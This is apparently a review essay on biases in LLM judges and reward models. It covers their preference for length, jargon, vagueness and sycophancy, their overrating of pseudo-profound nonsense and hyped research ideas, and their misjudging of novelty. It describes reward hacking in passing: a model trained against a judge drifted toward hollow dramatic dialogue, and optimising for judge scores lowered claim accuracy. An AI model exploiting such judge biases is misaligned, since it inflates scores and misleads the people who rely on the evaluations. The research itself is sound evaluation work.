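Reward models chose the longer response in 60.1% of pairs, compared with 33.7% for people. They chose the response with more jargon in 47.5% of pairs, compared with 20.9% for people. They chose the structured response in 89.5% of pairs, about as often as people did. The LLM judges differed from people most on length and vagueness. They also chose the sycophantic response in roughly 75 to 85% of pairs, while people were evenly divided.

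Some of these rewrites also changed the substance. In the paper's example for length, the short version says that exercise is good for the heart, and the long version adds types of exercise, a recommended duration and the name of a stress hormone. People usually preferred the short version even though the long one contained more information, which makes it harder to defend the reward models' preference for the long version on the grounds that it is more informative.

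The vague responses differed most in substance, because the prompt asked for an answer that touches on many aspects of a topic without detail on any of them. The questions were about research on language processing, and the researchers judged these pairs themselves. Reward models chose the vague response about 61% of the time and disagreed with the researchers on more than half of the pairs. For anyone looking for insight, this is the most worrying of the five results, since a broad survey can sound knowledgeable while teaching an informed reader nothing. The labels deserve some caution, though, because the researchers had also designed the test.

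The training data partly explains this. In a sample of 2,500 pairs used to train the reward models, human annotators chose the structured response 65.5% of the time when only one was structured, and the response with jargon 54.4% of the time when only one had it. A model can learn to use such features as a shortcut and rely on them more than people do. Across the five features, a feature's presence correlated at 0.36 with the reward models' choices on the rewritten pairs and at −0.12 with people's.

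Bharadwaj and colleagues then tried to train the reward models not to use the shortcut. They took training pairs in which neither response had the feature, had GPT-4o add it to the response that people had rejected, and trained the models to prefer the unchanged response. This took only 500 to 1,000 new pairs per feature, and the models' scores on a general test of reward models hardly changed. The models' disagreement with people fell by 22.7 points for vagueness (95% interval 9.4 to 36.0) and by 17.0 points for jargon (2.9 to 31.1). It rose slightly for structure and sycophancy, but those increases could be due to chance.

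The training worked less well for length. Afterward, the reward models chose the longer response 15.2 points less often, but their disagreement with people fell by only 3.4 points, which could be due to chance. The training always presented the longer version as the worse one, so it gave the models no examples for distinguishing useful detail from padding.

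## Impressive wording scored as depth

The vague answers that reward models preferred in Bharadwaj and colleagues' tests at least addressed the question. A sentence that sounds deep but means nothing is harder to judge. In 2015, the psychologist Gordon Pennycook and colleagues tested people on such sentences, which they called pseudo-profound bullshit. Twenty came from two websites that randomly insert impressive words into grammatical sentences, and ten came from the vaguer tweets of the self-help author Deepak Chopra. One example is "Consciousness is the growth of coherence, and of us."

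In that study, 198 people rated how profound each sentence was, from 1 ("not at all profound") to 5 ("very profound"). For comparison, they also rated ten mundane sentences, such as "Newborn babies require constant attention", and ten motivational ones, such as "Your teacher can open the door, but you must enter by yourself." The nonsense averaged 2.56, above the mundane sentences and below the motivational ones.

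### Models of 2022 and 2023

Herrera-Berg, Vergara Browne and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Models are biased to overestimate profoundness*, gave the same sentences and instructions to GPT-4 and five smaller models. All but one of the models rated the nonsense above the midpoint of the scale. The paper reports an average of 3.70, which may be for GPT-4 alone, since the paper's main statistics cover only that model.

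GPT-4 overrated the mundane and motivational sentences about as much as the nonsense, so its ratings were too high in general, not just for nonsense. It also ranked the three kinds of sentence in the same order as people did. The inflated ratings would matter little to someone picking the deepest few sentences, but someone who kept everything rated above 3 would have kept a lot of nonsense. Flan-T5, Vicuna and two versions of Llama 2 overrated nonsense more than they overrated the other sentences.

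People also overrated the nonsense, giving it an average of 2.56, between "somewhat" and "fairly" profound. More than 80% of them rated it at least somewhat profound, according to *Can AI be profound*, a post by the Australian Mathematical Sciences Institute. If a meaningless sentence deserves a 1, people rated it about 1.6 points too high and the models 2.7.

The exception was Tk-Instruct, a model trained to follow instructions on more than 1,600 tasks. It gave the nonsense low ratings, but it underrated the motivational sentences too, so it was no better at telling the two apart.

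Asking the models to think step by step made no reliable difference. GPT-4 did better when the prompt included one or three examples of nonsense and a note that the words have no meaning in combination. Its ratings of nonsense then fell below 3 and no longer differed significantly from people's, while its ratings of the other sentences stayed the same. The smaller models changed less and still rated nonsense too highly.

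This remedy may have taught GPT-4 to mark down mystical vocabulary without noticing the lack of meaning, because the examples used the same vocabulary as the test sentences ("karmic complexity", "spiritual creativity"). The motivational sentences don't rule this out, because their wording is plain. A better test would include a meaningful sentence written in mystical language.

*Mapping 'Profundity' in LLMs* (Thomas, 2026), a student project, gives some support to the worry about vocabulary. Thomas fed Llama 3 600 sentences, divided equally among literary quotations, pseudo-profound nonsense and mundane remarks, and examined the numbers the model computes internally as it reads. A classifier trained on those numbers could identify the three kinds with 98% accuracy. But the sentences differed inside the model mainly in how abstract their words were, and on that measure the quotations and the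 nonsense were close together. A model can therefore contain the information needed to tell quotations from nonsense and still give them similar ratings.

Herrera-Berg and colleagues suspect that part of the problem comes from reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which trains a model to produce answers that people rate highly. Llama 2 rated every sentence as more profound after RLHF than before. Thomas found that the three kinds of sentence were harder to separate in the version of Llama 3 trained with human feedback. *Machine Bullshit* (2025) reports that RLHF also increased empty rhetoric in what models write. Writing and judging are different tasks, but if human raters reward deep-sounding language, RLHF could teach a model both to produce it and to score it highly.

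### Newer models

Those ratings are now mostly of historical interest. The closest tests of recent models ask somewhat different questions.

The Star's *ChatGPT's taste for literary nonsense sparks alarm* (2026) describes how Christoph Heilig of Ludwig Maximilian University in Munich had OpenAI's models rate short texts out of 10 for literary quality. Heilig started with three plain sentences about a man walking down a rainy street and seeing a surveillance camera. In later versions, Heilig added words from categories such as the body, film noir and technical jargon, until the text was close to gibberish ("eschaton pooling in existential void"). Models from GPT-5 to GPT-5.4 rated the gibberish highly, even with reasoning turned on.

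Literary quality is not the same as depth, and some readers might also prefer the gibberish because the plain version was deliberately dull. The article reports no human ratings, but Henry Shevlin, a Cambridge researcher who commented on the work, doubted that people are very different from the models. Heilig also found that adding nonsense to an argument could raise or lower the models' rating of the argument itself, which is more relevant to judging insight.

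Heilig had published a similar experiment in August 2025, and afterwards noticed GPT models describing some of the test phrases as a "literary experiment". Heilig took this as a sign that someone at OpenAI had modified the chatbot to recognise them. If so, anyone repeating the test needs new phrases, because a model can recognise the published ones without having become better at spotting nonsense.

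Models from different companies also behave differently. BullshitBench tests whether a model challenges a question that makes no sense. Before the third quarter of 2025, models from every company accepted such questions at least half the time, according to The Stack's *Claude is much better at calling bull on nonsense prompts*. Anthropic's Claude models then began objecting to more than 70% of them, far ahead of GPT and Gemini. This difference is a reason not to apply Heilig's results to every current judge, although a model that objects to a senseless question might still overrate a senseless aphorism.

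In longer texts, impressive vocabulary may matter less. Moëll (2026), in *What is Good?*, damaged one feature of a text at a time and had reasoning models rate the results. Simplifying the vocabulary lowered scores by 0.41 points, with an uncertainty of 0.46, so the true effect could be zero. Damaging the structure lowered them by 2.8 points, and damaging the author's voice by 2.3. These results don't necessarily conflict with Heilig's, because a good passage still has structure and voice after its words are simplified, while a nonsense sentence has little except its words for a judge to score.

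Training a model against a judge can still expose the judge's preference for writing that only sounds deep. *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties* (2026) adds penalties during training when a model finds ways to score well with bad writing. In creative writing, the first penalty came at step 10, for dialogue whose lines sound dramatic but contradict or merely repeat one another, "creating the illusion of depth without coherent meaning". The model probably drifted toward such dialogue because the reward model scored it well.

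### Research ideas in 15 versions

A language model may score an ordinary idea in grand language above a better one in plain language. Du's *TitleTrap* paired each of a set of abstracts with three styles of title and found that even the title's style alone could change the review scores that GPT-4o and Claude gave.

Ji, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Style Wins, Substance Loses*, restyled whole ideas. They took 600 from papers at two machine learning conferences and had DeepSeek-V3 rewrite them. Their test set, SciStyleBench, contains 15 versions of each idea:

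- Three are baselines: the original, a paraphrase, and a plain version without rhetoric.
- Five change only the style. They make the idea wordier, set it in a grand vision, state it with too much confidence, stress its novelty or stress its applications.
- Three change the substance. A hollow version keeps the persuasive language but loses the support for it, a flawed version has weak logic, and an enriched version has more content.
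- Four combine these changes, for example by stating a flawed idea with great confidence.

The judges scored every version for novelty, feasibility, significance, rigour and clarity under three conditions: with no background reading, with papers from the idea's general field, and with the titles and abstracts of the 50 papers most relevant to the idea.

Ji and colleagues use three measures. The Style Bias Index is the average size of the change in score that comes from restyling:

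index = average of |(restyled − plain) − (paraphrase − plain)|

The plain score appears twice and cancels, which leaves a simpler formula:

index = average of |restyled − paraphrase|

An index of zero means that restyling never changes a score. Because the formula ignores the sign of the change, a judge that scores hype higher and one that scores it lower can have the same index. Random variation in the scores also raises the index. If each score includes independent, normally distributed noise with standard deviation σ, two scores for equally good texts differ by about 1.13σ on average. A standard deviation of half a point would then give an index of 0.56 even with no style bias. Measuring the average difference between the scores of two paraphrases would show how much of the index is noise.

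The Substance Recognition Rate is the share of pairs in which the judge gives the version with better substance a higher score. Each pair compares an enriched version with a plain one, a plain version with a hollow one, or a plain version with a flawed one. The Adversarial Win Rate is the share of pairs in which a strong idea in plain language outscores a weak idea in persuasive language. Both measures count a tie as a failure, so a judge that often gives equal scores can do worse than the 50% expected from random guessing without ties.

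Ji and colleagues point out that a low Style Bias Index means little without the other two measures. OpenReviewer, a version of Llama 3.1 8B trained to review papers, had an index of only 0.08 on papers from the general field, but it never scored the better version higher on either of the other measures.

Across four general-purpose judges and the three reading conditions, the index averaged 0.566, the Substance Recognition Rate 0.504 and the Adversarial Win Rate 0.554. The paper does not state the length of the scoring scale, so it is hard to tell whether 0.566 points is large. Clarity scores moved most, by 1.185 points, followed by feasibility at 0.702. If the five qualities count equally, novelty, significance and rigour moved by only about 0.31 on average. Some of the movement in clarity scores may be fair, since a wordier version can be less clear.

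Restyling changed 4.6% of the ideas selected for the top five and 15.9% of those selected for the top 30, or about five places in 30. Changes in rhetoric and framing moved an idea's rank by 1.9 places on average, while changes in substance moved it by 2.9.

Extra reading did not reliably help. When DeepSeek-V3.2 read the 50 most relevant abstracts, its index fell from 0.49 to 0.20. But its Substance Recognition Rate also fell, from 0.76 to 0.40, so the model may just have given more equal scores.

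### A module that detects style

Ji and colleagues also built SciStyleExtractor, a module that reads an idea before the judge does and leaves the judge itself unchanged. It gives the judge a note with the type of style, how far the text departs from neutral presentation, and a warning, for example not to reward elaboration.

The module is a small add-on to Qwen3.5-4B, trained on 2,000 pairs. The training setup used two copies of the same judge, one given an ideal note about the style and the other given the module's note. Training adjusted the module until the second copy's scores resembled the first's.

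With the module, the average Style Bias Index fell from 0.566 to 0.501, a drop of 11%. That average hides opposite changes in different judges. Each cell below gives a judge's result without the module, then with it, averaged over the three reading conditions:

| Judge | Style Bias Index | Substance Recognition Rate | Adversarial Win Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-4B | 0.64 → 0.38 | 0.80 → 0.89 | 0.90 → 0.95 |
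| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.98 → 0.62 | 0.14 → 0.57 | 0.12 → 0.94 |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 0.28 → 0.51 | 0.46 → 0.88 | 0.57 → 0.87 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 0.37 → 0.49 | 0.62 → 0.69 | 0.63 → 0.83 |

The index fell for the two smallest judges and rose for the two largest. Excluding Llama, the average rose from 0.43 to 0.46. The module therefore does not reliably make scores less sensitive to style, and it made the larger judges' scores more sensitive.

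The other two measures improved for all four judges. On average, the Substance Recognition Rate rose from 0.504 to 0.759 and the Adversarial Win Rate from 0.554 to 0.899. These gains may explain why the index rose for Qwen3.5-27B. A judge that stops giving nearly everything the same score will show larger score differences of every kind, including those due to style.

However, the paper counts the hollow and flawed versions among its 15 "style variants". If the module learned to label those versions too, its note would identify the ideas with weak substance, and the judge would have much less to detect on its own. Testing the module on ideas that people had written badly, in styles outside the 15, would show whether the gains extend to such writing.

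Simpler remedies did not work as well. Prompting the judge to consider style before scoring barely changed the three measures. Having a strong LLM write the note raised the Adversarial Win Rate to 0.853 but also raised the Style Bias Index to 0.999, apparently because the judges overcorrected.

The rewrites are fairly sound. Two annotators checked 240 pairs meant to differ only in presentation, and found the substance preserved in 92.5% and the quality unchanged in 89.7%. Quality was unchanged least often in the most hyped versions (82.5%), so some of the judges' score changes may be justified. The choice of judges is a bigger limitation. Even the largest, DeepSeek-V3.2, was not among the strongest models available in August 2026, and the results differ too much between judges to predict how a stronger one would behave.

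### Stating what experts already know

A text can also seem insightful to a judge because it states what its sources leave unsaid. *Who Prefers Structured Reasoning?* tested software that analyses a collection of documents and reports its findings, using 758 documents from machine learning, hand surgery and defence policy. A single prompt produced the baseline analysis. A longer pipeline used separate prompts to look for hidden assumptions, missing topics and recurring patterns, and to generate counterarguments to its conclusions.

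Model judges consistently scored the pipeline's analyses higher. The advantage across the three fields was 15.6 to 32.0% with Claude Opus 4.6 as the judge, 9.4 to 25.3% with GPT-5.2, and 7.6 to 26.9% with GLM-5, an open model. When judges from two model families compared the analyses directly, with no scoring criteria, they chose the pipeline's analysis 96.2% of the time.

Four experts compared the analyses without knowing which system had written them. Two preferred the baseline because it was more concrete and more careful with facts. One preferred the pipeline for its depth of inference, and one saw no meaningful difference. The judges had given the pipeline its highest marks for identifying unstated assumptions, but the two experts who preferred the baseline thought these assumptions were obvious to anyone in the field.

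According to the paper, specialists writing for each other usually don't state what every colleague knows, so a program that searches their papers for unstated assumptions will mostly find common knowledge. A model judge counts these assumptions as discoveries because none of the documents states them, but an expert already knows them.

Suppose an analysis of hand surgery papers contains the claim that the whole literature rests on the assumption that patients will do their exercises after an operation. This could be true and stated in none of the papers, but every hand surgeon would already know it, so it isn't insightful. To recognize that, a judge has to consider what the reader knows as well as what the papers contain.

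The paper predicts that any AI judge will make this mistake, which is a broader claim than its evidence supports. Some unstated assumptions are important because nobody has thought to question them. Before Einstein, physicists took for granted that all observers agree on which events happen at the same time, and making that assumption explicit was a great insight. A judge that ignored hidden assumptions would miss insights like this. A judge needs to distinguish assumptions that experts would recognise at once from those that would surprise them.

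Four experts are also too few to establish what experts in general prefer. Three of them had a preference, and only one of those chose the pipeline. If experts favoured the pipeline 70% of the time, at most one of three would still choose it 22% of the time. At the models' rate of 96%, that would happen less than 1% of the time. So the panel is decent evidence that experts don't share the models' near-unanimous preference, but weak evidence that they prefer the baseline. With only four people across three fields, any apparent difference between fields could also be a difference between individuals.

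The 96.2% figure shows, as the paper argues, that the preference does not depend on a particular set of scoring criteria. Explicit assumptions may still not be the cause, because output from a pipeline with several extra steps can also differ from the baseline in length, organisation and detail. For more convincing evidence, researchers could take two copies of an existing analysis, add to one a few assumptions that practitioners had marked as obvious, add equally long factual details to the other, and see which addition raised the judge's score more.

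Model judges were even more one-sided about fiction in *Does Reasoning Improve Psychological Depth in Large Language Models?* (2026). A panel of five judge setups chose a reasoning model's stories for their psychological depth 98.3% of the time, while people chose them 58.0% of the time. Three of the five setups used the same model, Llama 3.1 70B, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it seems.

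A model whose preference is very consistent can choose one text 96 or 98% of the time even if that text is only slightly better. Suppose each verdict depends on the real difference between two stories plus normally distributed noise. If that difference were 0.2 times the standard deviation of people's noise, they would choose the better story 58% of the time. A model that judged the same difference with a tenth of the noise would choose it about 98% of the time.

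## Research questions that judges call novel and experts do not

To judge a full research idea, a reader has to guess whether its method will work. A research question doesn't include a method, so it is a cleaner test of whether a judge can recognise novelty. Sinhahajari, Majumder and Poria (2026) built RQ-Bench, a set of such questions, in *On the Limits of LLM-as-Judge for Scientific Novelty Assessment*. Model judges usually rated GPT-5.5's questions as less obvious than those behind published papers, while two human experts tended to rate the published papers' questions as less obvious.

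### How RQ-Bench works

Sinhahajari and colleagues began with about 200,000 computer science papers from January 2025 to April 2026. They kept the most cited tenth of each subfield, and only papers that had appeared in a conference or journal. Papers don't always state their research question, so language models reconstructed it in four steps:

1. Qwen3.5-27B identified the earlier works that had most influenced the paper.
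2. Gemini 3.1 Pro listed the paper's main idea and contributions.
3. Gemini 3 Flash worked out which gaps in the earlier works the paper had filled.
4. Gemini 3.1 Pro turned the gaps and contributions into questions.

This produced 1,434 questions from 746 papers. Human checkers read 50 of them and agreed that the source paper addressed every one.

Six models then read the same earlier works, listed apparent gaps, and wrote five questions each. These rarely matched the authors' question. The closest of each model's five averaged between 1.0 and 1.3 on a scale where 0 means unrelated, 1 means the same topic but a different question, and 4 means the authors' question is fully covered.

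Two judges, Gemini 3.1 Pro and DeepSeek V4 Pro, scored every question from 0 to 3 on three qualities:

- **Originality:** 0 for a paraphrase of something in the earlier works, 3 for a framing that is absent from them.
- **Gap-addressing:** 0 if the question targets no gap, 3 if it targets a central one.
- **Non-obviousness:** 0 for the next experiment any reader would propose, 3 for a striking angle that the earlier works don't hint at.

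The prompt told the judges to compare each question only with the earlier works, not with the rest of the field. So a question that specialists had answered years ago could still score 3.

### Scoring separately and side by side

For each quality, the highest score among a model's five questions is compared with the score of the authors' question. When the two judges' results are combined, the model wins only if both judges score it higher, loses if either scores it lower, and ties otherwise.

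The judges scored the questions one at a time and then all six together. GPT-5.5 did best of the six models, and its combined results for non-obviousness were:

| Scoring | GPT-5.5 wins | Ties | GPT-5.5 loses |
|---|---|---|---|
| One at a time | 27.2% | 59.1% | 13.7% |
| Side by side | 49.1% | 36.8% | 14.1% |

The losses hardly changed, so the extra wins came almost entirely from ties. Sinhahajari and colleagues conclude that judges tend to break ties in favour of machine-written questions. That fits the results for GPT-5.5 but not for the weakest model, Qwen3-30B, whose wins rose from 15.5% to 20.4% while its losses rose from 44.3% to 51.9%. Side-by-side scoring seems to magnify the judge's existing preference.

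*Pairwise or Pointwise?* (Tripathi, Wadhwa and colleagues, 2025) reports a similar result for four open models. The models judged pairs of answers that followed a set of instructions equally well but differed in tone or wordiness. They gave both answers the same score 85 to 93% of the time when scoring them separately, but called a tie only 2 to 7% of the time when comparing them directly. In another test, making the losing answer more assertive, wordy or flattering reversed about 35% of direct comparisons and 9% of verdicts based on separate scores.

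However, Landesberg found that direct comparison picked better responses than separate scores did, and *Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution* (2025) cites evidence that it agrees better with people, even though verbosity and tone affect it more. Direct comparison probably makes both real and superficial differences easier for a judge to act on.

### Five attempts against one

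The model wins if any of its five questions beats the authors' single question. If all six were equally good and no two could tie, that would happen 5/6 of the time, or 83%.

Ties lower the 83% figure, but the best of five questions still has an advantage. Suppose every question, whoever wrote it, is equally likely to score 1 or 2. A single model question would then win 25% of the time and lose 25%. The best of five scores 2 unless all five score 1, which happens once in 32 times, so it would win 48.4% of the time, tie 50% and lose 1.6%. When Gemini scored questions one at a time, GPT-5.5 won 44.5%, tied 48.4% and lost 7.1%. When Gemini compared questions side by side, GPT-5.5 won 79.3%, still below 83%.

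So these win rates don't show that the judges find a typical GPT-5.5 question less obvious than a typical question from the authors. (The real advantage is smaller than in the example, because five questions by one model on the same papers will resemble each other.) The average scores have the same problem, since GPT-5.5's 2.08 for non-obviousness, against 1.55 for the authors, is the average of its best scores.

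The top scorer of several is also likely to be worse than its score suggests, because some of its lead is luck. *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops* (2026) gives a formula for the average overstatement:

overstatement = (1 − h²) × σ × κ

Here σ is the standard deviation of the candidates' scores, h² is the share of their variance that reflects real differences, and κ depends on the number of candidates (1.16 for five). If σ is 0.5 and half of the variance is noise, the best of five scores 0.58 points above the average candidate, and 0.29 of those points come from noise. For comparison, GPT-5.5's lead over the authors was 0.53 points.

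Comparing the authors' score with the average of the model's five scores would remove the advantage. There is other evidence that judges tend to favor machine-written ideas. In *Thousands of scientists find AI rarely says no in science* (2026), two judges gave AI-generated hypotheses novelty scores of 7.30 and 6.67, compared with 6.20 and 4.36 for the scientists' own.

### The experts' verdicts

Sinhahajari and colleagues then took 50 items from language processing and machine learning. For each one, two experts in those fields compared the authors' question with one of GPT-5.5's, without knowing which was which. The experts used the judges' rubric but assessed only non-obviousness.

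| Rater | Preferred the authors' question | Preferred GPT-5.5's | Tie |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expert 1 | 78% | 14% | 8% |
| Expert 2 | 56% | 38% | 6% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 8% | 82% | 10% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 18% | 52% | 30% |

The experts gave the same verdict on 60% of the items, while an expert and a judge did so on only 22 to 40%. Some of that difference follows from the table above, since raters who usually favour opposite sides can't agree often. Kappa allows for this, and the verdict counts are enough to calculate it:

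| Pair | Agreement | Expected by chance | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expert 1 and Expert 2 | 60% | 49% | 0.21 |
| Gemini and DeepSeek | 52% | 47% | 0.09 |
| Expert 1 and Gemini | 22% | 19% | 0.04 |
| Expert 1 and DeepSeek | 28% | 24% | 0.06 |
| Expert 2 and Gemini | 40% | 36% | 0.06 |
| Expert 2 and DeepSeek | 34% | 32% | 0.03 |

The judges' verdicts on individual items, then, barely predict the experts'. But the judges barely agree with each other either, and with 50 items even the experts' 0.21 could be chance. The difference in overall preference is the solid part of the result, but most of it comes from Expert 1, who chose the authors' question 39 times and GPT-5.5's 7 times, far too lopsided a split to be chance. Expert 2's split was 28 to 19, and someone with no preference would produce a split at least that uneven about a quarter of the time.

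The paper calls the GPT-5.5 question shown to the experts the "best-of-five" question but doesn't say who or what picked it. In one published example, it was the question that ranked highest among GPT-5.5's five in side-by-side scoring. The judges' win rates for GPT-5.5 on the 50 items, 82% and 52%, are also close to their rates on the full set, 79.3% and 53.3%, where the question each judge rated highest of the five was used. If the judges' verdicts on the 50 items came from the full-set scoring, GPT-5.5 had five attempts with the judges and one with the experts, which would exaggerate the gap between them.

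Selection can't easily explain Expert 1's verdicts, though. If the two sources were equally good, a question picked at random from the five should win about half the time. For selection alone to produce a 39 to 7 loss, Expert 1 would have to rate the judges' favourites well below GPT-5.5's average question. A cleaner test would give experts and judges the same two questions, or the same six.

*IntelliAsk* (Sharma, Vats and colleagues, 2026) avoided the problem by taking one question from each model. The questions were the kind a peer reviewer asks about a submitted paper. In blind ratings, experts gave human reviewers' questions an average of 1.57 out of 3, and those of the best model, OpenAI's o3, an average of 0.80. Models also predicted the experts' yes-or-no ratings badly. Without special training, GPT-5 was right 53% of the time and GPT-4.1 32%, when a coin toss would average 50%. These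 results only partly support RQ-Bench, because a good reviewer's question sticks closely to the paper, and the RQ-Bench experts objected to research questions that did so. *Old Ideas, Novel Problems* (Sternlicht, Shahid and colleagues, 2026) also found that judges did worse at comparing ideas for novelty when the comparison included machine-written ideas.

### Reference questions written with hindsight

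Gemini wrote the reference questions from lists of each paper's contributions, without input from the researchers, so a question can contain part of its answer. For example, one question was how a deliberate bias, introduced through a reward model that scores each step, could improve the accuracy of speculative decoding (a technique for generating text faster). The bias and the reward model are the paper's solution. Such a question sounds less obvious than one written by someone who doesn't yet know what will work. The human checkers wouldn't have caught this, because they only confirmed that the paper addressed the question.

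The reference questions also come from highly cited papers, which an expert in the field may recognise even in a blind test. Both problems favour the reference questions, and they may affect experts more than judges. Self-preference can't explain Gemini's verdicts, because Gemini wrote the reference questions and still preferred GPT-5.5's.

The generation prompt also disadvantaged the models by forbidding themes from outside the papers they were given, a restriction the authors didn't have. This makes the experiment a poor test of how good GPT-5.5's questions can be, but it doesn't explain the judges' mistakes, because they only had to assess the questions as written.

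### Narrow questions

The experts said that many of GPT-5.5's questions had the form of a research gap but were narrow and too close to the earlier papers. One item started from the paper on AlphaZero, a program that learned chess, shogi and Go by playing against itself. The authors asked how to use tree search in training language models to reason. GPT-5.5 asked what AlphaZero would need to play well under shogi's entering-king rule. Both experts chose the authors' question as less obvious, while both judges chose GPT-5.5's.

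Sinhahajari and colleagues first tried to measure narrowness with embeddings. An embedding is a list of numbers that represents a text, and texts about similar things get similar lists. If narrow questions stay close to the earlier papers, their embeddings should too. But GPT-5.5's questions were less similar to a single earlier paper than the authors' questions were. With one embedding model, the average similarity was 0.590 for GPT-5.5's questions and 0.612 for the authors'. With a second, it was 0.458 for GPT-5.5's and 0.538 for the authors'.

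The likely reason is that embeddings mostly capture subject matter, while narrowness is about how a question depends on a paper. The entering-king question introduces its own subject but makes no sense without AlphaZero. *An Axiomatic Benchmark for Evaluation of Scientific Novelty Metrics* (Liu and Zhai, 2026) found a related weakness in two embedding measures. Both almost always lowered a paper's novelty score when a copy or paraphrase of the paper was added to the earlier literature. But when paraphrases of a quarter of its claims were scattered across different papers, the score fell only 66% of the time with one measure and 53% with the other.

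Asking the judges directly about narrowness worked much better. They scored each question from 0 to 3 on source-boundedness, meaning how far it depends on an earlier paper's own method, data or results. The authors' questions averaged 0.47 and GPT-5.5's averaged 1.17. The comparison used the least source-bound of GPT-5.5's five questions, so having five attempts should have helped it this time. The same models had rated GPT-5.5's questions as less obvious, but they could evidently detect that the questions were narrow.

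The judges also scored whether a question merely asked for a diagnosis or a list of tests. When they scored questions one at a time, GPT-5.5's did about as well as the authors'. With Gemini as the judge, GPT-5.5 did worse than the authors on 0.5% of items. When Gemini saw the questions side by side, that share rose to 41.8%, although the prompt said to score each question independently.

It is less certain that narrowness explains the experts' choices. On the 50 items, the judges' verdicts on which question was less source-bound matched Expert 1's verdicts on which was less obvious 72% and 76% of the time, which Sinhahajari and colleagues treat as strong agreement. But the judges nearly always found the authors' question less source-bound, and always picking that question would have matched Expert 1 on 78% of the items. It would have matched Expert 2 on 56%, compared with 46% and 50% for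 the judges' verdicts.

Sinhahajari and colleagues also removed the restrictive rules from the generation prompt and had Gemini 3.1 Pro write new questions. When Gemini scored them, its least source-bound questions improved from 1.00 to 0.47, level with the authors' questions. Its best score fell from 1.81 to 1.46 for non-obviousness and from 2.39 to 1.90 for originality. The researchers infer that the judge wrongly scores narrow questions as novel. They may be right, but the rubric could be part of the cause, because it rewards framings absent from the earlier papers, and a very specific question contains details those papers lack.

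Two experts compared 50 of the new questions with the authors' and still preferred the authors', one by 62% to 24% and the other by 56% to 36%. Gemini preferred its own by 50% to 22%, while DeepSeek was nearly even at 40% to 38%. The disagreement is smaller than before, but the new prompt may not be the reason, because the model that wrote the questions had also changed. The new questions were still narrow, and the judges found the authors' question less source-bound on 70% and 62% of these items.

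### Relying on the judges' scores

Developers already rely on judges like these. *FirstResearch* (2026) describes a system that forms research questions. It reports that a DeepSeek judge gave the system the highest novelty scores and that a Gemini judge produced the same ranking. No experts reviewed the output blind. On RQ-Bench, judges from these two model families favoured questions that the benchmark's experts tended to reject, so the Gemini judge's agreement only weakly confirms the DeepSeek judge's scores.

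Yang and Shi (2026), in *Selecting LLM-Generated Hypotheses Raises Truth Beyond What an LLM Panel Expects*, tested what happens when a program optimises for such a judge. They had models make claims about how a neural network's settings interact, and checked the claims against published tables. The program repeatedly revised the procedure for generating claims to raise the novelty and quality scores given by Claude Opus. Scores rose for all three models that used the resulting procedure, but the share of their claims that was true fell by 46 to 68%. This was one procedure from one run, so another might do less harm.

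## How small changes to the instructions alter novelty verdicts

Researchers who use a model to judge novelty usually write their own prompt, and two sensible prompts can produce opposite verdicts. Sternlicht and colleagues tested GPT-5.4 on 154 pairs of ideas, each with one idea from a highly rated paper and one written by a machine. GPT-5.4 chose the paper's idea as the novel one 93.5% of the time with a prompt that mentioned reviewers, but only 40.9% of the time with a similar prompt that didn't.

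### Novelty labels from peer reviews

Sternlicht and colleagues took their reference labels from the public reviews of ICLR 2026, a large machine learning conference. Claude Opus 4.6 copied out the passages in which reviewers called a paper's contribution new or unoriginal. A doctoral student checked 50 of these passages blind and agreed with the model's reading of 47. The reviewer was discussing something missing from the abstract in only one of those 47, so a judge that reads just the abstract usually sees what the reviewer was assessing.

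A paper had to meet every condition in one of these columns:

| | Novel | Less novel |
|---|---|---|
| Comments on originality | Positive from most reviewers, negative from none | Negative from most reviewers, positive from none |
| Decision | Accepted | Rejected |
| Average rating | Top tenth of its research area, at least 6 | Bottom tenth of its research area, at most 3.5 |
| Average contribution score | At least 3 | At most 2 |
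| Papers | 154 | 145 |

These 299 papers are about 2% of the 13,763 that received a decision, according to a retrospective by ICLR (2026). The conditions are so strict because experts often disagree about ideas, but few would dispute a unanimous verdict on a paper from the top or bottom tenth. *Modeling Authentic Research Trajectories* (Li and Chen, 2026) cites a blind study in which experts agreed on 56.1% of rankings, when guessing would give about 50%.

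The test is easier than real use, where most ideas fall somewhere in between. The novel papers also had better ratings overall, so a judge could do well by recognising good papers without assessing novelty. Language models may also have written some of the reviews. Miryam Naddaf reported in *Nature* that the company Pangram Labs classed about 21% of the conference's reviews as fully AI-generated.

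### Machine-written ideas as the less novel side

People mostly use novelty judges on machine-written ideas, so Sternlicht and colleagues built a second, mixed set. It pairs each of the 154 novel ideas with one by Claude Sonnet 4.5. Sonnet received only the name of the research area and had to produce a novel idea in one pass, without access to the literature. Opus 4.6 removed experimental results from the human abstracts because the machine-written ideas had none.

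The labels in the mixed set assume that a quickly generated idea is less novel than the idea behind a top paper. This isn't obvious. The blog post *The Novelty Problem* describes a blind study in which 79 expert reviewers rated machine-written ideas as more novel than those of other researchers. But the human ideas in the mixed set come from papers that reviewers had singled out for their originality.

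A computer science professor checked the assumption on 30 pairs without knowing who or what had written each idea. The sample included all 21 mixed pairs that Opus 4.6, the best judge, had failed to judge correctly, because these were the most likely to be mislabelled. Another four were pairs with ideas by GPT-5.4 that it had misjudged, and five were pairs it had judged correctly. The professor chose the human idea all 30 times and considered none of the machine-written ideas novel. One of these was a system for learning how sounds, images and text cause one another, which the professor called a "generic shallow combination" of old techniques.

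This is good evidence for the labels, though it comes from one person, who may have recognised the style of machine-written abstracts.

### Six judges and one change at a time

The judges were GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2, GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Claude Opus 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.6. Newer models existed when the study appeared, but the training data of these six ended before the submission deadline, so they are unlikely to have seen the papers.

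In pairwise judging, each model compared each pair of ideas six times, three times in each order. The idea chosen more often won, and an even split was a tie. In pointwise judging, each model decided three times whether an idea was novel enough for a top conference, and the majority verdict counted.

The standard prompt asked the model to act as a senior reviewer, defined novelty, and warned against giving credit for haphazard combinations of known methods. Sternlicht and colleagues then changed one thing at a time:

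- **Prompt:** P1 drops the warnings, and P2 drops the definition as well. P3, P4 and P5 are much shorter prompts for comparing pairs.
- **Related papers:** the judge also sees five abstracts of earlier work.
- **Reasoning effort:** low instead of high.
- **Format:** a short research plan instead of an abstract.
- **Number of calls:** a third as many.

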